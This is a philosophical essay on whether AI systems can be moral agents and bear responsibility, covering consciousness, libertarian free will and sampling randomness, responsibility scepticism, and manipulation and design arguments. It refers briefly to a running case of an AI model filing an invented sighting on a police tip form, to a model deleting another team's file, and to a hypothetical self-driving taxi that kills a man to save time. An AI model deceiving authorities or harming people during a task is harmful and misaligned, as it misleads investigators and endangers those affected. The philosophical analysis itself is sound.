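A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent and that algorithms are partial zombies, since they do some of what people do but feel nothing. Both lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

Véliz argues that a moral reason has to matter to the agent who acts on it, and that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. If a zombie standing on a woman's foot moves when she says that it hurts, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. People can sympathise with someone in labour without having given birth, but they need to know what some pain is like. This argument follows Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally.

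Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. She writes that one can only programme an algorithm, never persuade it, and that a killer robot could not become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its actions. Current models sometimes refuse tasks on moral grounds, and they sometimes change what they do when a user gives them a reason. Véliz could reply that none of this matters to the model, but then her whole argument depends on the link between feeling and valuing. Her example of psychopaths is a weak test of that link. In her view, they are intelligent but cannot appreciate morality, yet they do have experiences, even if some psychopaths seem less sensitive to pain. They are better evidence that sentience is not enough for moral agency, which she accepts, than that it is necessary.

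### The dispute between Levy and Madva

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy uses zombies to argue for the opposite conclusion, that responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something. He thinks it does require access consciousness, which a being has if information is available to it for reasoning, memory and action. Alex Madva reconstructs the argument in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019). Zombies lack phenomenal consciousness but can do everything we can do. We can do whatever is sufficient for responsibility, so zombies can too, and phenomenal consciousness is therefore unnecessary. Levy doubts that anybody is responsible, because of the part luck plays in what we do, but this argument is about what responsibility would require. List similarly separates consciousness from free will, since he thinks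 a zombie could choose freely but a being that passively underwent experiences could not.

Madva, following Strawson, holds that zombies can't do everything we can, because they can't feel the reactive attitudes. A zombie could shout that it will never forgive someone, but it would feel no rage. Smith and Vickers require an inner life for responsibility for much the same reason. Madva finds it absurd to wholeheartedly blame a being that we know for certain can feel nothing in response, and just as absurd to let such a being blame us.

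One of Madva's examples is Zed, who has brief spells in which he experiences nothing but acts like himself. During one spell, he tearfully tells a close friend how deeply sorry he is. The friend might well feel cheated on finding out, and want to have the conversation again. The example is persuasive about apologies, which are partly meant to express a feeling. But suppose Zed had spent the spell writing a false tip to the police, after thinking through how it would affect the inquiry. It is much harder to believe that the missing experience would excuse him. Madva can accept this, because he thinks a responsible agent needs a general capacity for experience, which Zed has, rather than a particular feeling behind every act. But in that case, Zed's example doesn't show that a being without the capacity would be exempt from responsibility.

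Blaming someone who can't feel the blame isn't always absurd, since people blame the dead. But the dead had feelings when they acted, so this doesn't settle the matter either. Madva admits that both sides ultimately appeal to intuition. Levy thinks phenomenal consciousness can't matter because it makes no difference to what we can do, while a follower of Strawson thinks it must make a difference because it so obviously matters.

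### Semler's four capacities

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) imagines a team that wants to build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give the robot any ability except consciousness. Semler examines one by one the four capacities that seem necessary for moral agency, and argues that the team could give the robot all of them.

The first is action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either, and an intention is mostly a plan.

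The robot would also need moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. It could never know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad. That is roughly the concept we use when we think about somebody else's pain. Semler compares it to knowing that sandpaper is rough without having touched any.

In Semler's account, an agent that responds to moral reasons must recognize them, count them as reasons, and act on them. If the quick way home would injure a bystander, the agent has to notice this, count it as a reason against going that way, and take the longer route because of it. Véliz thinks that the agent must also feel moved by the reason. Semler replies that people can reason their way to a moral decision when they don't feel moved, or when their feelings favor the wrong choice.

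Moral understanding, the fourth capacity, means grasping why something is wrong. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved, which include following an explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these obviously requires feeling. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they have no idea what its suffering is like. Véliz would say that they extrapolate from their own pain. Semler doubts that this explains their understanding, since a person who has been sad but never depressed can't work out from sadness what depression is like. Semler also imagines a zombie that harms someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler sees no good reason to exempt it from responsibility merely because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like.

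Semler then answers two objections. One is that a robot without feelings would have no motive to act morally. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for pleasure, so they already accept that moral acts can have other motives. A non-conscious agent could want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires of that sort than selfish ones, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying those.

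The other objection is that Semler has weakened the idea of a moral agent. Semler replies that the robot can act for moral reasons, and that anyone who still objects must name the further capacity it lacks and explain why that capacity requires consciousness. This reply shifts the burden of proof but does not quite prove the point. Semler admits that the claim about understanding is partly speculative, because no existing being understands morality without having any experiences. Semler also admits that the argument does not refute theories of responsibility centred on emotion, such as Strawson's.

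The robot may also be much more capable than a language model, and Semler doesn't claim that existing systems even have moral concepts. Current agents' strongest claim is probably to the capacity for action. When asked why it is wrong to lie to a murder inquiry, they can produce most of what is on Hills's list, but we don't know how far those explanations guide what they do. On Semler's view, researchers can investigate that by experiment. Véliz's view also requires a model to feel something, which nobody can reliably test, so a model could pass every such experiment and still be exempt from responsibility.

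## Libertarian and sceptical views of AI agency

Semler's robot could have all four capacities even if everything it did had been settled before anyone built it. Libertarians think such a robot would still not be responsible because, given the past, it could not have chosen otherwise. Sceptics go further and say that nobody meets the requirements for blame, including the people who built the robot.

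### The consequence argument

The case against compatibilism usually begins with van Inwagen's consequence argument. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes his own short version, and complains that libertarians had been saying much the same for centuries. Spelled out, the argument has six steps:

1. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything that anyone does today.
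2. Nobody has any say over the remote past.
3. Nobody has any say over the laws of nature.
4. Nobody has any say over what the past and the laws together entail.
5. If nobody has any say over certain facts, or over whether those facts lead to a further one, then nobody has any say over the further fact.
6. So if determinism is true, nobody has any say over what anyone does today.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with step 5. Together with an uncontroversial principle about logical truths, it implies that if nobody has any say over either of two facts, nobody has any say over the two together. Suppose a woman leaves a coin in her pocket. She has no say over its not landing heads, because she couldn't make it land heads even if she tossed it. The same is true of tails. But she does have a say over its landing neither way, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen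 accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by redefining what it is to have no say. Compatibilists more often dispute the second or third step, arguing that if someone had acted differently, the past or the laws would have been slightly different too.

A language model with a fixed random seed is a small deterministic system. It has no control over its weights, its prompt or its seed, and these determine its reply, so by step 5 it has no control over its reply. This version of the argument doesn't depend on whether the universe as a whole is deterministic. A libertarian can therefore exempt the seeded model from responsibility and still hold people responsible, provided that human brains leave more outcomes open than the model does. List's answer, that the model has alternatives at the level of its beliefs and goals, will not satisfy someone who requires the physical facts to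 leave the choice open.

### Kane's self-forming actions

If free choices have to be undetermined, something must still make them the agent's own. Event-causal libertarians think ordinary causes, such as a person's desires and beliefs, produce the choice but leave more than one outcome possible. Agent-causal libertarians think the person causes the choice directly.

Robert Kane's theory is the best-known event-causal theory, although he now rejects the label. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) imagines the trial of a young man who beat someone to death during a robbery. As the court hears how his parents neglected and abused him, some of the spectators' anger shifts to the parents. The spectators begin to wonder whether his upbringing fully determined what he did or left him responsible for some of it.

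Kane holds that a person is ultimately responsible for an act only if they are at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to bring it about. If a young man's character guaranteed that he would beat someone, he is ultimately responsible for the beating only if he helped to form that character through earlier choices. The same condition applies to those choices, and so on back to infancy, unless some of them had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these undetermined choices self-forming actions.

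Most free acts can then be determined. An honest witness who is unable to lie under oath may still deserve credit for telling the truth if she became honest partly through choices that could have gone the other way. Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, therefore agrees with Frankfurt that people can be responsible for something they could not have avoided, but denies that this could be true of everything they ever did.

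Self-forming actions happen when people are torn between motives. In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She feels she should stop and get help, but she also wants to keep walking for the sake of her career. Kane suggests that this conflict creates chaos in her brain, which magnifies tiny undetermined events in her neurons, so that nothing settles in advance which motive she will act on. Whichever it is, she will have acted for a reason of her own.

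### Adding chance to a language model

Indeterminism is much easier to put into a language model than to find in a brain. Suppose a model has reached the Philadelphia tip form and is choosing between two tokens, one that would begin a description of the page and one that would begin an invented sighting. Their scores are 2 and 1, respectively. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the description is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73, and the probability of the sighting is about 0.27.

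The software then draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the description if the number is below 0.73. If a seed produces 0.81, the model will begin an invented sighting. The 27% is a frequency across many seeds, since any one seed fixes the outcome.

Suppose that engineers replace the seed with a device that measures whether single photons pass through a half-silvered mirror. On the usual reading of quantum theory, nothing in the past settles what number the device will give. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* notes that there are also deterministic readings and that physicists have not agreed on which reading is correct.) Either token could then come next given the same weights, prompt and history of the universe, so the model has the open future that libertarians say free will requires.

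The model doesn't seem to have gained any control, because only the source of the numbers has changed, and the model doesn't produce them in either case. Over 1,000 runs it would start inventing a sighting about 270 times with either source, and nobody could tell from its text which one it was using. The model influences what happens through its scores. If engineers raise the temperature to 2, the probabilities move to 0.62 and 0.38, so chance matters more relative to the scores.

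Some event-causal libertarians reply that indeterminism adds an opportunity to do otherwise, and that this opportunity is itself a kind of control. But an opportunity has little value to an agent that cannot use it, and the model cannot influence the photon.

Some theories of the human brain have a similar structure. The neuroscientist Peter Tse thinks that neurons set criteria in advance and that partly random signals then determine what meets them. Someone who tries to think of a politician might come up with Margaret Thatcher, but might come up with Barack Obama if we could rewind the universe. A language model answering the same request does something very similar when it computes its scores and then samples. Samuel Michaelides, writing in the 2025 proceedings of AISB, a British society for the study of AI, objects that Tse has put a determined process and a random one in sequence, which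 doesn't amount to a middle way between them. The objection applies just as well to the language model.

### The luck objection

Suppose the model with the photon device runs twice from exactly the same state, and describes the page on one run but invents a sighting on the other. Nothing about the model before the draw explains the difference, so it looks like luck, and it seems unfair to blame an agent for a difference that is only luck. The same objection applies to the businesswoman. If she walks on, there is a possible world with exactly the same past in which she stops, and nothing about her up to that moment explains why she walks on rather than stops.

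Libertarians can answer that both outcomes have an explanation. If the businesswoman walks on, her ambition explains it, and if she stops, her conscience does. Holton (2009), in *Free Will IV*, a set of MIT lecture notes, uses David Lewis's distinction between plain and contrastive explanation to show what this answer leaves out. If the decay of a radium atom sets off an alarm, we can give a plain explanation of why the alarm rang by describing how the decay triggered it. We can't give a contrastive explanation of why it rang rather than staying silent, since nothing determined that the atom would decay. Holton thinks we want the contrastive kind for free will. That may ask too much, because we often blame people without being able to say why they gave in to temptation this time and not last time. But if a plain explanation is enough, the model's output has one too, at least if its scores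 reflect something like reasons.

Kane himself replies that chance can interfere with an action without making the agent less responsible for it. He imagines three assassins who each kill a prime minister. Because of undetermined twitches in their arms, one had a 50% chance of hitting the target and another 80%, while the third was certain to succeed. It would be absurd to give the first assassin half the third's prison sentence, because all three did what they were trying to do. A lawyer who argued that the death was a matter of chance would probably fail.

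This works well for an agent with one aim. If a model were trying to deceive the police and a random draw might have stopped it, its success would still be its own doing. But in the sampling example, an unlucky draw would have led a model to start a false tip when it was only trying to describe the page. That is more like an assassin's shot missing its target and hitting a bystander, and it gives the model a partial excuse.

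To make the businesswoman responsible whichever way she chooses, Kane has to say that she is trying both to stop and to walk on. A separate network in her brain works towards each goal, and each network creates noise that the other has to overcome. Whichever wins, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do. People don't notice making two efforts, but they don't notice the parallel processing involved in vision either.

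### Whether a model could have a divided will

Training could plausibly give a model competing dispositions, such as one to complete its task and another to avoid deceiving people, and researchers could look for both in its activations. The draw matters a great deal when the two are evenly matched, because the scores are then close together, but it hardly matters when one is far stronger. A gap of 5 between the scores gives the higher-scoring option a probability of over 99%. Chance therefore makes the most difference when the model is most torn, as it does for the businesswoman.

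In Kane's account, however, the noise that hinders one motive comes from the other, so the obstacle is part of the agent's own will. The photon device would produce the same numbers whether the model was choosing between honesty and its task or between two synonyms. Engineers could perhaps build a network in which competing processes disturbed each other through undetermined events in the hardware, but standard chips are designed to prevent this.

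Kane also expects agents to stand by their choices. He describes a self-forming choice as a "value experiment", in which a person tries out one way of living that her past allows but doesn't require, and takes responsibility for it. A model can write that it stands by what it did. To test that claim, engineers could overwrite the token that the model drew and then ask it to explain the choice. If it defended either option equally well, its endorsement would be poor evidence that it had settled its will. People often fail similar tests. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of them explained why they had chosen it.

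The biggest obstacle for current models is probably that their choices don't form them. The businesswoman who walks on may find it easier to do so again. A model that invents a sighting has the same weights afterwards, although the choice stays in its context and may influence the rest of the task. Training by reward comes closer to what Kane describes, because the model's own attempts do change its weights, but a grader judges what it should become.

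It is debatable whether people meet Kane's conditions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that trying to make each of two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. In another of Kane's examples, a man tries to shatter a glass tabletop and succeeds, although chance might have stopped him. The encyclopedia argues that his success counts as free only because his attempt was free, so Kane still has to explain what makes the businesswoman's two efforts free. Kane says earlier free choices shaped them, but that can't be true of a person's first such efforts. He and Alfred Mele reply that responsibility starts small. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if he might have snatched it, and he can build on that as he grows up. This is plausible for children, who keep what they learn from such choices, but a model that starts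 every conversation from the same weights keeps nothing from earlier conversations to build on.

Mele has also described a theory that would suit language models better. Chance comes earlier in this theory, affecting which considerations come to mind during deliberation, and the decision then follows from them without further luck. When a model reasons in writing, sampling affects which considerations come up. With the photon device, whether a model thought of the murder victims' families would be undetermined, and everything after that could follow reliably from its reasoning. This is at least a sensible place for chance, since it doesn't interrupt the step from judgement to action. Other libertarians object that if people have no say over what comes to mind, and this settles their decision, then by step 5 of the consequence argument they have no say over the decision.

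### Søvik's non-conscious robots

An event-causal libertarian can set a much lower standard than Kane's. In *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, Atle Søvik (2022) assumes that human consciousness is not physical and that robots are not conscious. He argues that robots could still have much the same free will and responsibility as people.

Søvik's argument begins with what the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio calls the autobiographical self, the store of memories that gives someone an identity over time. Søvik thinks babies have no free will. Innate desires or chance drive their actions, but they remember what turned out well, and these memories start to influence what they do next. The results then alter their memories. For example, a child who feels ill after eating too many sweets may come to want them less. Although a self cannot bring itself into existence, it can gradually cause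 much of its own content. Søvik thinks controlling a choice simply means causing it, so people have more free will the more their autobiographical self influences what they do, and the more that self is a product of their own earlier choices.

Indeterminism matters to this theory for two reasons. First, it keeps the causes of a choice from running back unbroken to a time before the agent was born, which allows Søvik to identify the self as the cause of one thing happening rather than another. Second, it makes blame more important, because blaming a thief can affect which possible future comes about, whereas in a determined world, whether anyone would blame him and what would result were settled long ago.

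Søvik's notion of responsibility is weaker than that of most libertarians. He rejects basic desert and adopts Manuel Vargas's revisionist theory, on which holding people responsible is a general strategy for improving their behaviour by influencing how they deliberate. On this view, an agent can be responsible if praise and blame can change what it does through a normal process of reasoning. Søvik sees no reason why a robot could not meet this condition. Some robots already adjust their behaviour to people's facial expressions, and one could design a robot to treat praise as a good result and blame as a bad one.

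Much of this happens without conscious thought in people as well. A man leaves the toilet seat up, his wife complains, and the next time he puts it down without thinking. In one of Damasio's experiments, people drew cards from two decks using clues that followed a hidden rule. Several minutes before they consciously worked out the rule, they began to sweat when they were about to draw from the wrong deck. Søvik admits that the man has at least once understood a complaint, whereas a robot never understands anything in the full sense and feels nothing when someone blames it. He therefore distinguishes conscious from non-conscious responsibility. A robot would have enough non-conscious responsibility once it could tell right from wrong in most new situations. Until then we would blame its designer, but we would increasingly blame the robot as it changed itself.

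Indeterminism matters less to Søvik's theory than he suggests. Vargas, whose theory he borrows, is a compatibilist, and blame can improve an agent's behaviour just as well in a determined world. Søvik also allows the indeterminism to come from a machine's experiences, so even a robot with a fixed seed might meet the condition if it interacted with unpredictable people. Kane, by contrast, requires the indeterminism to arise in the agent's own will. Current language models fit Søvik's theory only in part, because they seldom keep what they learn during use. An agent that stored its users' complaints and consulted them before acting would fit it better, even if all its choices were determined.

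### Agents as causes

Agent-causal libertarians would say that Søvik has left out the agent. When we say that a stone broke a window, we mean that an event, the stone's hitting the glass, caused another event. Holton defines agent causation as the view that agents, rather than events, cause free acts, and that nothing else determines the agent to cause them. In Timothy O'Connor's version, which is the most detailed, a free decision consists in a person's causing herself to have an intention, and we can't reduce this to her desires or brain states causing the intention.

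Agent causation is supposed to explain how a choice can be undetermined and still be up to someone. Critics reply that the luck objection still applies. If Leo tells the truth but might, with exactly the same past, have caused himself to lie, nothing in that past explains why he told the truth instead. Defenders such as O'Connor can answer that the difference is how Leo used his free will, but to anyone who already doubts that such a power exists, this sounds like a description of the problem. Holton adds that if we explain Leo's choice by what he wanted, we are again describing one event causing another.

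Whatever its merits, the theory gives a libertarian two good reasons to exclude present computers. One is that a computer leaves the agent nothing to do. Engineers design chips so that each step follows from the one before, and if anything beyond those steps affected the result, they would treat it as a fault. The photon device opens a gap, but the photon fills it. If the model as a whole were somehow settling the draws, the numbers would either drift away from what physics predicts, which engineers could check, or happen to match it perfectly, which would be a remarkable coincidence. (Derk Pereboom raises much the same problem for agent causation in people.)

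The other reason is that agent causation requires a single thing to be the cause, and in an AI system that thing is hard to identify. The same weights may serve thousands of conversations at once on many machines. The agent might be the weights, one running copy or one conversation, but none of these looks much like a persisting individual. Even Søvik concedes that without consciousness a machine is "just bits and pieces", with no subject among them.

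Both reasons could also count against people, since a brain too is made of parts that follow physical laws. Yaren Duvarci, in an abstract in the AISB proceedings, accepts this and uses it to argue against physicalism. If everything about us is physical, the agent disappears from the account of what we do, so if we have free will, physicalism must be false. O'Connor instead thinks the power to cause one's own choices emerges when matter is organised in the right way. This view excludes a server rack but gives him no obvious reason to exclude every artificial system that could ever be built.

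Some philosophers now hold that all causes are things, including electrons, rather than events. This makes agent causation much less mysterious, but an electron may then be an undetermined cause of what it does without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that free agents might differ from other causes because they act for a purpose. If so, an agent-causal libertarian would have to ask whether AI agents have purposes, the same question compatibilists start with.

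Libertarians also face a problem about humans, because nobody knows whether the brain contains undetermined events at the points where libertarian theories require them. If it doesn't, a model with a photon device meets at least one libertarian condition that no human has ever met.

### If nobody deserves blame

Responsibility sceptics accept the objections that libertarians and compatibilists make to each other. Pereboom agrees with libertarians that people don't deserve blame for acts that trace back to causes beyond their control, and in his *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* he compares such people to victims of manipulation. He agrees with compatibilists that undetermined events would not give people the control they lack. He thinks agent causation would, if it existed, but that the evidence is against it.

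Galen Strawson's argument against ultimate responsibility does not rely on determinism. He argues that people do what they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for the way they are, at least in the respects that matter. They would therefore have to have made themselves that way through an earlier choice. But they would have made that choice because of the way they were then, and so on back to a time before they could choose anything. Adding chance to the sequence would only make them lucky or unlucky. The same argument applies to a language model, with training in place of genes and upbringing.

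So a sceptic agrees that Claude Haiku 4.5 does not deserve blame in the basic sense for the false tip, but thinks the same of a teenager who sends one for fun and any engineer who was careless about the test. People often exempt AI on the grounds that it never chose what it is, and assume that humans are different. Sceptics remove this difference by lowering the status of humans, whereas Martela and Søvik reduce it by raising the status of machines.

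Sceptics still think some behaviour shouldn't be tolerated. Caruso and Pereboom (2022) base responsibility on three forward-looking aims: protecting people, reconciling those who have fallen out, and moral formation (helping wrongdoers become better). *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* explains that Pereboom regards this as a form of answerability, which makes sense as long as wrongdoers can respond to reasons, even if they lack free will.

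The need to protect people can justify restricting an AI, just as it can justify restricting a person. When Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, it acted on the same principle as a court that keeps a dangerous driver off the road. Caruso and Pereboom compare detaining dangerous people to quarantining carriers of a disease, which we do without thinking that they deserve it. Quarantine also has limits, because we owe the people we confine decent treatment and as much freedom as safety allows. Whether a developer owes a model anything similar depends on whether the model has interests, which scepticism about blame doesn't settle.

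Reconciliation hardly applies to the false tip, since the police had no relationship with the model to damage and took their complaint to the company. It is less clear whether moral formation applies. If someone explains to an agent why a fake witness statement could hurt a bereaved family, and the agent then leaves the form blank, it has responded in roughly the way Pereboom wants, though it may not remember the exchange the next day. Retraining lasts longer, but it often rewards better behaviour without giving the model any reason for it. Kokko makes the related point, in a paper on reasons-responsiveness, that it is only sensible to hold an agent responsible if it can treat being held responsible as a reason.

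A sceptic can therefore still distinguish most adults from most AI agents, but only by how well they respond to reasons and how long the effects last, both of which come in degrees. In another abstract from the AISB proceedings, Ting Huang would drop even the word "moral" and speak only of "consequence for action", a tool for influencing the behaviour of humans and other beings.

Many philosophers are unwilling to give up the belief in moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, critics fear that doing so would undermine morality, damage personal relationships and leave society unable to deal with crime. Optimistic sceptics reply that we could keep most of what we value in these areas without the belief. If the critics are right that people deserve blame, they need to explain why, and it is not enough to say that people,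 unlike models, chose to be what they are.

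## Whether being designed and trained removes responsibility

Compatibilists agree with sceptics that nobody chose the genes and upbringing that made them who they are, but they don't think this excuses everyone. They disagree among themselves about whether it matters how a person acquired her values. Some consider only what she is like now, such as whether she can recognise reasons and act on them, and whether she endorses her desires. Others add a condition about her history, because two people could be alike in all these respects even if one developed her values gradually and somebody implanted the other's overnight. For people, this dispute is mostly about imaginary cases, but it applies to real language models, because any values a model has result from a company training it.

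### Plum, Beth and Ernie

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument uses imaginary manipulation to try to show that all compatibilists are wrong. Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, explain that Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions, since his reasoning responds to reasons and he approves of the desires he acts on. Only the origin of his selfishness varies:

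1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning so egoistic that he is certain to decide on the murder, which he would not otherwise have done.
2. Scientists program him at the beginning of his life to reason in this way.
3. He grows up in an egoistic society that gives him the same tendencies.
4. Nobody manipulates him, and he acquires the tendencies through ordinary causes in a deterministic world.

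Most people would excuse Plum in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases is big enough to make Plum responsible, and concludes that neither Plum in the fourth case nor anyone else in a deterministic world is responsible.

In an earlier version of Pereboom's four-case argument, the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment. Kristin Demetriou objected in 2010 that Plum was then hardly acting at all, and Pereboom reduced the neuroscientists' role to a single intervention. Matheson, in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015), thinks this change was unnecessary. Engineers can similarly alter an AI model's activations at every token or only once, but ordinary training is more like Pereboom's second and third cases.

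Alfred Mele's best-known case concerns two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, and she has thought carefully about those values for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly has brainwashers erase Beth's values and install a copy of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and completely approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every respect that matters.

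In another of Mele's cases, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her complete knowledge of the laws of nature and the state of her deterministic universe to create a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Many people think Ernie isn't responsible for doing so, or is less responsible than he would be if the same zygote had come about naturally. Unlike Beth, he never had other values to erase. A newly trained model is like Ernie in this respect, but a model that its developers retrain after release is a bit more like Beth.

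### Present structure or history

Harry Frankfurt held that the origin of a person's motives doesn't affect how free their choice is, so he would have to say that Beth is as responsible for her choices as Ann is for hers. De Marco and Cyr call this a hard-line reply. Michael McKenna tries to make it easier to accept by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. An open-minded person who starts with the fourth case should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible, since that is the question in dispute. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should still be undecided when she reaches the first. Defenders of the hard-line reply also point to new parents and religious converts, whose values can change radically without their foreseeing or controlling the change. We usually still hold such people responsible.

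This is a fair answer to Pereboom, but it doesn't explain why Beth seems so different from Ann. Historical compatibilists say that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* gives an example of such a capacity, which is being able to change the strength of one's desires to fit one's judgement. Mele's exact condition is narrower. As *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* quotes it, an agent is not responsible for an act if, roughly, all of these are true:

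1. For years, the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The agent was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent bypassing, to which the agent did not consent, suddenly transformed the values and made the act attractive.
4. The change left the agent nothing of the old values with which to resist.

None of this describes Ernie, so a historical compatibilist can excuse Beth and still blame him. It doesn't describe most models either. Even a model that its developers retrained after release was probably never responsible for its earlier values. But the condition is only sufficient for an agent not to be responsible, so a model that doesn't meet it could still be exempt for some other reason.

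Fischer and Ravizza's theory is also historical, because an agent must make the mechanism behind her acts her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see that her choices affect the world and accept that she is a fair target of blame, and she must base both beliefs on the evidence. Children usually come to hold these beliefs as their parents praise and scold them. The evidence requirement excludes agents whose beliefs were implanted by someone else. Beth's brainwashers could have made her accept responsibility for her new way of thinking, but she would then be accepting it because of the brainwashing rather than the evidence.

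A language model will readily write that a mistake was its own. If it does so only because training rewarded such statements, its acceptance of responsibility looks implanted. But if it does so because it found that it had deleted a file another team needed, it has at least some of the evidence that a child has for accepting responsibility, for as long as the conversation lasts.

### The argument that engineered robots lack autonomy

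Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually argue that robots lack a capacity such as consciousness. Engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by supposing that robots have every capacity that moral agency might require, including emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their own values. They think such robots would still lack autonomy because engineers gave them those capacities.

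The argument relies on Mele's account of when a person's values are authentically their own. A value is not authentic if the person is compelled to have it, meaning that they cannot get rid of it and did not bring about that inability themselves. De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, discusses Mele's example of Pat, a mediocre father who spent years turning himself into a wonderful one. Pat's values are now so strong that he cannot act against them in some situations, but he made them that way. A robot, by contrast, cannot do anything, even learn, without an objective, which engineers have to supply, for example as a function that scores outcomes. The robot cannot get rid of this objective, and everything it learns later depends on it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, add that if robots cannot be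 moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible as members of a team with humans either.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing may determine what people are like, but they object that engineering is the wrong kind of determination. They also say, following Mele, that compulsion doesn't have to come from an agent, which makes it hard to see how people escape the same objection. Evolution gave us an aversion to pain and a need for company before we had any say, and hardly anyone could shed them. Hakli and Mäkelä's example of a human who changes his values is a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with the killing and ends up as a peace activist. Presumably the killing began to trouble him because of something he hadn't chosen. If one starting value that someone can't shed undermines everything that develops from it, the activist isn't autonomous either.

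The argument also needs changes to fit language models. A scoring function guides part of their training, but it is usually separate from the model and plays no role once the model is in use. The trained model may not aim at high scores. However, it cannot shed the dispositions that training left in its weights, which are more like a character than a single goal. Some of these dispositions conflict, and a model might use one to criticise another, as the mercenary did.

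Robots might be responsible even if they lack autonomy. Fischer argues that we react to manipulated people as we do because they have lost autonomy, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. After Beth is manipulated, her life is in an obvious sense no longer her own. But if she cheated a student to get more time for philosophy, it isn't clear that we should excuse her.

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) reply to Hakli and Mäkelä but defend only attributability. In their example, Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit, detects a man lying in a narrow lane, infers that stopping would delay it and that nobody will find out, and drives over him. A human driver who did this would be ruthless, even if a bad childhood or evil neuroscientists had made him so. Altehenger and colleagues think the same is true of the taxi.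 How an agent became ruthless may make it unfair to punish the agent, but it doesn't make the agent any less ruthless.

That seems right about ruthlessness, but their theory makes the taxi's blameworthiness depend awkwardly on its designers. They blame Tesber because it lacks a desire to avoid killing people and this lack explains what it did. A dog lacks the desire too, but they don't think the lack explains a dog's behaviour, because no dog could easily have had such a desire. Tesber could have had it, since a programmer could have added it or trained the taxi differently. So on their theory Tesber qualifies for blame, and the dog does not, partly because Tesber's makers could easily have given it the desire, and it is at least as natural to blame the makers for not doing so.

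### Design as covert manipulation

In a related 2023 argument, Simon Courtenage distinguishes between limiting someone's options and interfering with how they choose. If X secretly ensures that Y can only do things that harm Z, Y may still be responsible, because Y may really want to do one of them. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like altering Y's mind, because the design determines what the machine will want and how it will choose. In his view, random choices don't make the machine responsible, because its designers decided that it should follow them. Letting it rewrite its own code doesn't either, because it would decide what to change by standards that came from the original design.

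Companies are also designed, through their charters and founding purposes, yet people often blame them. Courtenage's explanation is that a company is made up of people with wills of their own, which its founders did not design. These people can change the company's aims, as when a board adopts an environmental policy. Developers can change a machine's aims too, but they are not part of the machine.

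Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. They argue that a group has no autonomy of its own because its members always control it, so responsibility ultimately lies with the members. This is a difficulty for Courtenage. If a company's acts are free only because its members are free, it is unclear why the company deserves any blame beyond what the members deserve.

Courtenage allows that a design might be weak enough to leave a machine responsible, for instance if someone built a robot to make people happy and let it learn how. This exception applies more plausibly to language models than to most machines, because their developers choose data and rewards but leave most particular actions open. Nobody at Anthropic, for example, seems to have designed the "persistence" that the company now wants to reduce. But a machine isn't free just because it turns out differently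 from what its designers intended.

### What each answer would cost a designer

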